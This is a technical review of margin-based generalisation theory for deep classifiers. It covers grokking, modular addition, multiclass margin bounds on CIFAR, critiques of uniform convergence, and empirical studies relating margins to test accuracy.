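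The capacity term has to use the same norm as the margin. If a million weights are each at most 1 in absolute value, their Euclidean norm can be as large as 1,000. A network trained with Adam could widen its $\ell_\infty$ margin while its Euclidean margin shrank, and a bound that used the Euclidean norm would get looser.

### When training mostly rescales the scores

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks trained on grokking tasks come close to enlarging their weights without changing their direction, so the scaling objection matters for these tasks. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, mostly without weight decay. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up with the existing weights, and in the output layers the cosine of the angle between them rose to as much as 0.9. They call this naïve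 loss minimisation because it lowers the loss by scaling up the scores without changing the predictions.

Large raw margins can also stop learning altogether. To compute cross-entropy, a program adds $e^{-m}$ to 1, where $m$ measures how far the correct score is above the others. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ passes about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient for the correct class disappears, and the normalised margin stops its slow growth. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 40% of the possible additions, this happened before test accuracy had improved at all.

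They then removed the rescaling. Their method, $\perp$Grad, subtracts from the gradient $g$ the part that points along the weights:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\langle \theta, g\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta .$$

With this change and no weight decay, a small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorisation first.

Most of the late movement in this experiment was rescaling, which did not improve test accuracy, as the critics would expect. But the remaining movement was enough for the network to generalise, and there is reason to connect it with normalised margins. If the steps are small, $\perp$Grad keeps the norm of the weights constant. In a homogeneous network, the loss can then fall only if $\log(1/L)/\|\theta\|^k$, the smoothed margin of Lyu and Li, rises. Prieto and colleagues mainly tracked accuracy and weight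 norms, so the connection is based on this calculation, not on measured margins.

In a more direct test of raw margins, Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding error and trained small transformers on addition modulo 31 with AdamW. With weight decay, the margin stops growing near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where the shrinking steps balance the decay, so the final margin depends on $\epsilon$. They also tested StableMax, a replacement for the exponential that Prieto and colleagues had designed to avoid the rounding error. The results below use 32-bit arithmetic and three to five random starts.

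| Loss | $\epsilon$ | Final margin | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-entropy | $10^{-8}$ | 17.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Corrected cross-entropy | $10^{-12}$ | 27.4 | 99.6 ± 0.7 |
| Corrected cross-entropy | $10^{-16}$ | 36.8 | 99.0 ± 2.3 |
| StableMax | $10^{-8}$ | 3,200 | 97.3 ± 4.7 |
| StableMax | $10^{-12}$ | 5,661 | 95.6 ± 2.0 |
| StableMax | $10^{-16}$ | 6,313 | 97.3 ± 4.3 |

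Doubling the margin did not improve accuracy, and models with margins in the thousands were slightly less accurate than those with margins near 18. These differences in accuracy are mostly within the variation between runs, so they are not evidence that large margins reduce accuracy. But the table shows that raw margins predict accuracy poorly when the loss or the optimiser's settings change.

Within a single run, margin and accuracy can still rise together. On a harder task modulo 97 without weight decay, ordinary cross-entropy reached 61% test accuracy, hit the rounding limit and dropped to 23%. With the corrected version of the loss, the margin grew past that limit and accuracy rose to 85%. The weights may have changed direction as well as grown, so this result doesn't show whether accuracy rose with the raw margin or the normalised one.

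Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The lowest average loss in the run by Soudry and colleagues, 0.00003, corresponds to a margin of only about 10. But in the 16-bit format bfloat16, the limit on the margin is about 5.5, which corresponds to a loss of 0.004. An image classifier that computed its loss in that format could reach the limit early in the terminal phase.

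### Modular addition

The best case for normalised margins comes from modular addition, where researchers can work out what the widest-margin network looks like. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, did this for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Earlier work had found that trained networks solve the task with waves. To add $a$ and $b$ modulo a prime $q$, they give each candidate answer $c$ a score like

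$$\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{q}\Big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The whole number $k$ sets the frequency of the wave.

With a single wave and $q = 97$, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so the margin is only 0.002. Averaging the waves of all 48 frequencies keeps the right answer at 1 and gives every wrong answer a score of $-1/96$, which raises the margin to 1.01. The scores 1 and $-1/96$ are also the cosines in a simplex ETF with 97 classes.

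Morwani and colleagues prove that in every sufficiently wide network with the widest possible margin, each neuron uses a wave of a single frequency, and every frequency is used by at least one neuron. Other networks fit all the sums without such waves, but their margins are narrower. In experiments, networks trained with a small penalty on weight size approached the predicted margin and developed the predicted waves.

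This explains which solution training tends to reach, but not why it does so late. The theorem also assumes that the training set contains every possible sum, so no unseen examples remain to test generalisation.

Mohamadi and colleagues address both points with the same kind of network. Early in training, a network with typical starting weights behaves much like a kernel method, which compares inputs using a fixed similarity function. They prove that kernel methods that treat all the numbers alike can fit the training sums but cannot generalise unless they see at least a constant fraction of all $q^2$ sums. A network with a large $\ell_\infty$-normalised margin needs far fewer, because the fraction it needs is inversely proportional to the cube root of $q$, apart from logarithmic factors. Making the modulus eight times as large therefore roughly halves the fraction.

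The delay then arises because the network first memorises as a kernel method would, and generalises only after it has left that phase and widened its normalised margin. In the experiments, the similarity function hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it.

The account is incomplete because Mohamadi and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training reaches a large margin, and they used gradient descent with a small explicit penalty on the largest weight as a stand-in for Adam. The papers also use different norms. Lyu and Li normalize the margin by the Euclidean norm of all the weights, Mohamadi and colleagues by the largest weight, and Morwani and colleagues by the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed norms. Each norm suits its theorem, but trying several on a new network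 and keeping the one that matched its test accuracy would provide very weak evidence for the account.

Image classifiers also differ from modular-addition networks in their test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase. A network that has only memorised its training sums gets almost all other sums wrong, so a change in the direction of its weights can raise its test accuracy from near zero to near 100%. VGG on CIFAR-10 already labelled most test pictures correctly when its training error reached zero, and its test accuracy rose by less than a percentage point after that. Its early training had evidently found features that work on new pictures, whereas the kernel phase in modular addition fails to find features that work on new sums.

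## Whether the bounds are small enough to be informative

Even if normalised margins keep growing in the terminal phase, so that the Multiclass Margin Bound keeps falling, the guarantee is of little use when it starts very high. Test error typically falls by about half a percentage point during this phase. On CIFAR-10 the bound allows a 35% error rate even without its capacity term, and on CIFAR-100 it allows more than 1,400%.

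### The bound on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Gao and colleagues give the confidence term only in an appendix, not in the main statement of their theorem. I calculated the figures below from their full formula; they do not appear in the paper. I used $\delta = 0.05$, for 95% confidence, and left out the capacity term because the Rademacher complexity of a deep network's function class is unknown. The empirical term is zero in the terminal phase.

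CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. Every class has nine rivals, so the confidence term is

$$9\sqrt{\frac{\ln(10 \times 9/0.05)}{2 \times 5{,}000}} \approx 0.25 .$$

No margin can exceed $K$, the largest possible score difference, so the log-log term is smallest when $K = \gamma$. Then $\log_2(4K/\gamma) = 2$, and the term is

$$9\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.11 .$$

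CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and only 500 images per class. The last column of the table is for a problem roughly the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,300 images per class.

| Term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.246 | 10.9 | 80 |
| Log-log, at its smallest | 0.106 | 3.7 | 23 |
| Sum | 0.352 | 14.6 | 103 |

Further training cannot lower either term, since the confidence term is constant and the log-log term is already at its minimum. In the table by Papyan and colleagues, VGG's test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.15% to 11.35% in the terminal phase. To prove that this improvement happened, the guarantee would have to be below 12.15% by the end of training, but it never drops below 35%.

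More data would help only slowly, because both terms shrink with the square root of the number of pictures per class. Reducing their sum to half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 would take about 25 million pictures per class. On CIFAR-100, it would take more than 100,000 per class just to get the sum below 1.

The capacity term loosens the bound further, even in a very easy case. Suppose the features were fixed in advance and fully collapsed to a simplex ETF, so that training only had to find the last layer. The formula of Kakade and colleagues for linear classifiers then gives a capacity term of about 0.68 on CIFAR-10. The other terms bring the bound to about 1.05, so it is vacuous even before accounting for the fact that the features are learned.

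### The cost of separate pairs

These numbers are large mostly because of the union bound over pairs of classes. A two-class problem with all 50,000 pictures would have a confidence term of 0.0055. On CIFAR-10, adding up nine copies of this term multiplies it by 9. Each copy uses a tenth of the pictures, which multiplies it by 3.2, and dividing the failure probability among 90 pairs multiplies it by 1.6. Together these steps make the term 45 times as large. On CIFAR-100, the same steps make it about 2,000 times as large.

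Nothing in the problem requires paying the confidence term once for every rival class. A proof can instead use a single margin for each picture,

$$s_y(x) - \max_{y' \ne y} s_{y'}(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the network is right. The confidence term then appears once, and the number of classes matters only through the complexity of these margins. Defenders of the margin explanation can therefore reply that the fault lies in one loose proof.

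### How sharper bounds depend on the number of classes

The maximum in this formula is what makes the complexity hard to bound. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, developed the general method of bounding test error through margins and Rademacher complexity. For several classes, the standard approach since then removes the maximum with the inequality

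$$\mathfrak{R}\big(\max\{h_1,\dots,h_C\}\big) \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H}_1) + \dots + \mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H}_C),$$

where $h_c$ is the function that computes the score for class $c$, and $\mathcal{H}_c$ is the set of such functions. According to Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-class SVMs*, the resulting bound of Koltchinskii and Panchenko grows with the square of the number of classes. The maximum leaves out the correct class, so it is a different function for each possible label. Handling the labels one at a time costs a factor of $C$, and the inequality costs another.

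Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed (2014) removed one of these factors. They replaced the margin with

$$\min_{y'}\big[s_y(x) - s_{y'}(x) + \theta\,\mathbf{1}_{y'=y}\big],$$

where $y'$ now runs over all the classes, including the correct one, and $\mathbf{1}_{y'=y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The correct class contributes the value $\theta$, so the result is the ordinary margin with a cap at $\theta$. The ramp loss is already zero for margins above $\gamma$, so a cap at $\gamma$ or higher costs nothing. The proof no longer needs a separate maximum for every label, and the bound grows only linearly with $C$.

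Lei and colleagues found a further loss in the inequality itself, which treats the classes as if they were independent. If there are two classes with one weight each, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the pair of weights lies in a disc. The inequality allows both weights to reach 1 at once, which enlarges the disc to the square around it. With $C$ classes, the disc becomes a ball and the square becomes a cube, whose corners are $\sqrt{C}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

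To keep the joint limit on the weights, Lei and colleagues used Gaussian complexity, which replaces the coin tosses in Rademacher complexity with normally distributed random numbers. They then used Slepian's lemma, which compares the largest values of two Gaussian processes, to remove the maximum without separating the classes. Their bound grows with $\sqrt{C}$ if the limit applies to the Euclidean norm of all the weights. With a different norm, close to the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors, it grows only with $\log C$.

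In *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (2017), Lei, Dogan and colleagues obtained a bound that grows logarithmically with the number of classes for the Euclidean norm too. If no score changes by more than some small amount, the margin changes by at most twice that amount, however many classes there are. The Gaussian argument measures the change in all the scores together, which loosens the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{C}$. The 2017 proof instead approximates the set of functions with a finite list that is accurate for each score separately. The result covers multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, like the last layer of an image classifier.

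| Bound | Growth with the number of classes | Increase from 10 to 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko | $C^2$ | 10,000-fold |
| Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed | $C$ | 100-fold |
| Lei and colleagues, 2015, Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{C}$ | 10-fold |
| Lei and colleagues, 2017, Euclidean norm | $\log C$ | 3-fold |

For a fixed total number of training pictures, the terms of the Multiclass Margin Bound grow roughly as $C^{3/2}$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so they increase about 1,000-fold between 10 and 1,000 classes. This scaling is worse than that of the bound Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed published nine years before Gao and colleagues published theirs.

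*Tight Risk Bounds for Multi-Class Margin Classifiers* (2015) gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, which implies that growth slower than linear in the number of classes is hardly possible without extra assumptions. Lei and colleagues get their better dependence by limiting the weights of all the classes jointly.

In the 2015 bound, the confidence term is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, about 0.018 for both CIFAR datasets. For the fully collapsed last layer with features fixed in advance, these refinements reduce the whole bound from 1.05 to about 0.22 on CIFAR-10, and from 40 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100. So the reply about loose proofs is largely right, and for ten classes the refinements make a vacuous guarantee informative. But this holds only for a linear classifier whose features do not depend on the training set, and even there the guarantee is far too loose to explain a difference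 of half a percentage point in accuracy.

### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett and colleagues bound the complexity of the whole network. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$ and $n$ training examples, their Theorem 1.1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\gamma > 0$,

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \widehat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R_A}{\gamma\, n}\,\ln(\text{width}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

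$$R_A = \Big(\prod_{i} \|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\left(\sum_{i} \Big(\frac{\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns. The reference matrices $M_i$ are fixed in advance. Zero is a suitable choice for AlexNet, and the identity is suitable for a ResNet because its layers adjust their input.

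The proof approximates each layer's outputs with a finite set and then tracks the approximation errors through the network. Each later layer can magnify an error by at most its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms.

The number of classes, $C$, does not appear explicitly in the bound because the proof covers whole matrices at once instead of one score at a time, but it can still affect the bound through the norms. If the last layer is a simplex ETF and its reference matrix is zero, the ratio of the layer's two norms is $\sqrt{C(C-1)}$, or about 9.5 for ten classes and 99.5 for a hundred.

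The product of spectral norms is a more serious problem. If each of ten layers can stretch a vector by up to a factor of 2, the product is 1,024. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks with a given limit on this product is at least proportional to that limit. A better proof therefore cannot remove the product unless it uses a narrower class of networks.

Bartlett and colleagues used their theorem to compare networks, not to calculate a guaranteed error rate. They found that normalised margins distinguish networks trained on true CIFAR-10 labels from those trained on random ones. They also tracked the product of spectral norms during training. The product rose with the excess risk (test error minus training error) and was larger for random labels. It kept rising after the excess risk levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

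The distribution of normalised margins converged during training, although the weights continued to grow. This counts against the margin explanation, because the bound stops tightening once the distribution converges. But the experiment used one architecture without weight decay, and a small remaining shift in the margins would be hard to see in plots of the distribution.

### Values computed on real networks

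Margin theory has kept improving for simpler classifiers. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) considers two-class problems in which many simple rules vote. If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, its bound becomes

$$c\left(\frac{d\,\Gamma(n\gamma^2/d)}{n\gamma^2} + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the simple rules and $\Gamma$ is a function of $n\gamma^2/d$. Apart from $\Gamma$, the first term falls to a quarter when the margin doubles, and both terms shrink in proportion to $n$ instead of its square root. The theorem only states that some constant $c$ exists, so it gives no number for a particular classifier.

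The best recent bounds for image classifiers are not margin bounds. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with earlier ones, none of which is a margin bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) bounded the error of networks with random noise in their weights. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used compressed networks, and Bazinet and colleagues (2026) used a separately trained substitute network.

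| Dataset | Source of the bound | Test error (%) | Guaranteed limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | 2.5 | 17 |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | not given | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
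| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | not given | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 19.4 | 44.6 |

Göring and colleagues split the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. They label each extra network's left-out pictures by a vote among the nearest training features, then measure how often the vote is wrong and how often the network's prediction differs from it. On a further set of unlabelled pictures, they measure how often the extra network's prediction differs from that of the network trained on everything. The full network can make a mistake only if the vote is wrong, the extra network differs from the vote, or the two networks differ from each other, so the sum of the three rates, plus allowances for chance, is an upper bound on its error.

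For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Adding the allowances for chance gives a limit of 12.4%. These allowances alone are several times as large as the typical late improvement, and the gap between the limit and the test error is about 16 times as large as that improvement.

An ordinary test set gives a much tighter guarantee than any of these methods. If a network misclassifies 4.3% of 10,000 new pictures, its true error rate is below about 4.7% with 95% confidence. People who only want the error rate therefore don't need a generalisation bound. The purpose of a bound is to identify which property of the network keeps the error low.

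The property Göring and colleagues study is how closely features from the same class cluster on held-out images. This is closer to the explanation based on unseen examples than to the one based on training margins. They also trained networks on house numbers with a penalty that pushed features of the same class apart in every hidden layer. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy dropped towards chance. Han and colleagues had found no such harm when they discouraged clustering on CIFAR-10, but the reward they used changed the clusters much less and acted on the last layer's features.

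### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

All the margin bounds above rest on uniform convergence, which means that training and test performance are close for every function in a class at once. Because deep networks can fit random labels, theorists usually narrow the class to networks that training is likely to produce. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that uniform convergence can fail even for this narrower class.

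They first tested existing bounds, including the spectral one, on five-layer networks trained on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They updated the weights after each picture and stopped when 99% of the pictures had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell with the number of pictures $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the norms of the weights grew. At these rates, ten times as many pictures would reduce test error to about 37% of its value and make the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when the networks were trained on larger batches.

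To show that the trouble lies deeper than the choice of norm, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a two-class problem. Each input has a signal part, $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other part, $x_2$, is noise. It consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step for the $n$ training examples, which gives it the weights

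$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_{2,i}.$$

On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in favour of the right class. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 if $D$ is 1,000 times $n$. The classifier then misclassifies fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs.

On a training example, the noise is correlated with the weights, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise vector. This adds about 32 to the margin, bringing it to about 36. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes about $-32$, so the classifier gets all of these altered examples wrong.

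The altered dataset is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all classifiers. Every classifier has its own bad dataset, and there are too many of these bad datasets to exclude them all. The bound must therefore cover some classifier that is almost always right on new data but always wrong on one of the remaining datasets. As a result, the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$ when the test error is at most $\varepsilon$, even if the class contains only accurate classifiers that this training method produces.

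A margin bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt{n}$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the linear capacity term $4XW/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$ is about 3.8 for every $n$. Memorised noise contributes 32 of the 36 and doesn't help classify new inputs.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions around the training examples, which rarely affect new inputs but make uniform bounds too large to be informative.

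Their theorem does not rule out every bound for image classifiers. It covers two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed test error, and may not apply to a purely one-sided bound. They say existing techniques are in effect two-sided and hard to change. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which Papyan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used. A constructed example shows that uniform convergence can fail, but not how often it does on photographs.

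By a classical theorem, uniform convergence holds whenever a class of functions can be learned in general. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, this does not guarantee that uniform convergence can explain the success of one algorithm on one distribution.

### Bounding a simpler substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained predictor itself. They propose applying it to a related but simpler predictor, which they call a surrogate. If $\hat{h}$ is the trained predictor and $Q$ the surrogate, the expected gap between test and training error splits into three parts:

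$$\big[\text{test}(\hat h) - \text{test}(Q)\big] + \big[\text{test}(Q) - \text{train}(Q)\big] + \big[\text{train}(Q) - \text{train}(\hat h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the second part. In the example with signal and noise, one possible surrogate keeps $w_1$ and sets $w_2$ to zero. It makes no mistakes on either set, so the second and third parts are zero. The first part is small because a direct calculation can show that the noise rarely changes the answer on a new input.

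Negrea and colleagues work out two cases. In the first, inspired by Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, they obtain the surrogate by discarding a little of the information in the training data, and prove that it belongs to a class with a small uniform bound. The second is linear regression with more features than examples, where the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly can still predict well. No class that reliably contains this predictor has a small uniform bound. But under the conditions used in earlier work, uniform convergence works for a surrogate that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Negrea and colleagues first stated this result under weaker conditions and later corrected it.

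Their defence saves the method but makes the proof harder, because someone has to find a suitable surrogate and show separately that the trained network makes nearly the same predictions on new data. The margin explanation would then have to use the surrogate's margins, which could be quite different from the trained network's. In the example above, the surrogate's margin is 4 instead of 36. The theorem of Gao and colleagues applies directly to the trained network and does not distinguish it from a surrogate.

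### Accurate classifiers with uninformative margins

*Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis, 2021) studies the same difficulty with more than two classes. Benign overfitting means fitting every training example exactly, including any noise, without losing accuracy on new data. The paper considers linear classifiers whose inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, where each input is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise.

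In enough dimensions, every training example becomes a support vector of the multi-class support vector machine. On every example, the correct class's score then exceeds each other score by the same amount, as it does at full collapse to a simplex ETF. The solution is also the same as the one from fitting the labels exactly by least squares with the smallest possible weights. Training with cross-entropy therefore gives the same test error as training with squared error. Wang and colleagues show that the condition behind this equivalence also holds under neural collapse.

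They then derive bounds on the test error directly from the distribution of the data, and give conditions under which it becomes small. Earlier work on two classes allows a direct comparison with margin theory. In $p$ dimensions, margin bounds guarantee good accuracy only when the signal-to-noise ratio grows faster than $p^{1/2}$, but growth faster than $p^{1/4}$ is enough to achieve it. When the number of dimensions rises from ten thousand to a hundred million, the first threshold increases 100-fold and the second only tenfold. Between the two thresholds, the widest-margin classifier is accurate, but its margin gives no useful guarantee.

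The widest margin can still be the right solution, since the accurate classifier here is a support vector machine, but the size of that margin does not explain the classifier's accuracy. The direct analysis succeeds because it uses the positions of the class centres and the distribution of the noise, which a margin bound ignores. However, it requires a strong assumption about the data, which photographs do not satisfy.

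### Vacuous bounds that still rank networks

A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly. If a bound always equalled 100 times the true error, it would exceed 100%, and so be vacuous, for every network with an error rate above 1%, but the network with the lowest bound would always be the most accurate. A bound of 50% for every network would not be vacuous, but it would be useless for comparing them. To explain the late rise in test accuracy, a bound has to rise and fall with test error during training, and its absolute size matters less.

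The large constants in the Multiclass Margin Bound don't interfere with comparisons between networks trained on the same dataset, or between epochs. The confidence term is the same in each case, so it cancels, leaving only terms that depend on the margins and the complexity of the function class. Bounds can also still rank networks under Nagarajan and Kolter's result, which shows that certain bounds cannot fall much below 1 in certain problems, because their values can still differ between networks.

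However, a vacuous bound gives no mathematical reason to trust how it ranks networks. If the bound on the error rate is 3 for one network and 2 for another, both bounds hold whatever the two error rates are, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the ranking still agrees with test error, that is an empirical regularity and needs separate evidence.

The evidence from the spectral bound is mixed. Bartlett and colleagues found much larger normalised margins on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, in line with the datasets' difficulty, and random labels reduced the margins on MNIST too. But the margins for CIFAR-100 with true labels were about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, although a network trained on random labels has learned nothing that carries over to new pictures. In Nagarajan and Kolter's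 MNIST experiment, networks trained on more pictures had lower test error but higher bounds.

Both failures come from comparing networks trained on different data. The training set and architecture stay fixed during the terminal phase, so a bound could still follow test error there.

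## Whether margins predict test accuracy in experiments

A bound that is too large to guarantee anything can still correctly identify what improves test accuracy, but experiments are needed to show this. Researchers have compared margins with test accuracy in thousands of networks, and some have deliberately set the margins. Most of this work compares different trained networks, whereas the late rise in test accuracy happens within a single training run.

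### Boosting and the smallest margin

The dispute began with boosting, which trains many simple classifiers one after another and combines them by weighted vote. Each round gives more weight to the training examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. The margin of an example is the weighted share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class. If 70% of the weighted vote goes to the correct class and 30% to one wrong class, the margin is 0.4. Because the shares add up to 1, scaling up all the votes doesn't increase the margin.

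Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) found in *Boosting the margin* that test error could keep falling after training error reached zero. When they boosted decision trees on a dataset of printed letters, training error was zero and test error was 8.4% after 5 rounds. Test error fell to 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000. The smallest margin at the same points was 0.14, 0.52 and 0.55, so most of the change in both came by round 100. They concluded that growing margins explained the improvement.

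Breiman (1999) tested the margin explanation with a boosting method called arc-gv, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Its smallest margins were larger than those of ordinary boosting, but its test error was higher.

In *How boosting the margin can also boost classifier complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) pointed out that Breiman had given the trees in both methods the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper and therefore more complex. In bounds for voting classifiers, making the simple classifiers four times as complex cancels the benefit of doubling the margin. Reyzin and Schapire then repeated the comparison with trees that make only one split. Arc-gv still had a larger minimum margin and higher test error, but its margins were smaller overall.

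The smallest margin can mislead because it belongs to a single example, which adds very little to a bound whose threshold is set above that margin. A classifier can therefore have a larger smallest margin than another and still get a worse guarantee, if most of its other margins are narrower. The theorem of Gao and colleagues on growing margins concerns only the smallest margin, which failed to predict test accuracy in Breiman's experiment.

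### Margin distributions in hidden layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used the whole distribution of margins and measured it in several layers. For each correctly classified training picture, they calculated

$$\frac{s_y - s_{y'}}{\|\nabla s_y - \nabla s_{y'}\|},$$

where $y'$ is the strongest rival class and the gradients are taken with respect to the outputs of the chosen layer. This estimates how far those outputs would have to move before the two scores tied. To remove the effect of scale, they divided it by the overall spread of the layer's outputs.

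They summarised each layer's distribution with five numbers, such as the median and quartiles, which gave 20 numbers per network across the input and three hidden layers. They used a linear formula in the logarithms of these numbers to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explained, for networks not used to fit it.

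| Margins used | 216 plain networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output scores, spectrally normalised | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

Margins help predict test accuracy, and normalising them improves the predictions. But the best predictions require margins from several layers, while the Multiclass Margin Bound uses only the differences between output scores. The margins that Bartlett and colleagues proposed, which come from a bound based on output margins, predicted the gap between training and test accuracy less well.

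The networks also differed far more than a single network does during the terminal phase. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues varied width, dropout, weight decay, normalisation and data augmentation, and the gaps of the plain networks ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points. Some networks did not fit their training sets because their weight decay was so strong. Even when $R^2$ is high, the prediction errors are large compared with the late gain. If the gaps of the CIFAR-10 ResNets were spread evenly over their range of 6 to 13.5 points, an $R^2$ of 0.81 would mean a typical error of about 0.9 points. The median late gain that Papyan and colleagues recorded was 0.35 points.

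Margins and test accuracy could also be correlated because something else affects both. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) describes 100 convolutional networks that started from random weights of different sizes. Networks with larger normalised margins had lower test error, and the area under the curve of sorted margins predicted their relative performance. The size of the starting weights could have affected both margins and test error, without either affecting the other.

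### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to separate causes from such coincidences. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, dropout and learning rate, and trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations. Including repeated runs and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

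Their main statistic is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. To show what the values mean, they also ranked the networks by each network's true gap plus random noise. If there are no ties, the last column of the table can be calculated from $\tau$.

| Measure | $\tau$ | Pairs ranked correctly |
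|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Path norm | 0.370 | 69% |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.374 | 69% |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | 22% |
| Product of spectral norms divided by margin | −0.570 | 22% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% |
| True gap with noise of 10 percentage points | 0.241 | 62% |

The margin here is the 10th percentile of the margins on the training set. Ranking networks by it worked little better than chance, and dividing a norm by it hardly changed the norm's performance. An appendix table gives the inverse-margin figures with the opposite sign, but the paper's text agrees with the positive value, which means wider margins went with smaller generalization gaps.

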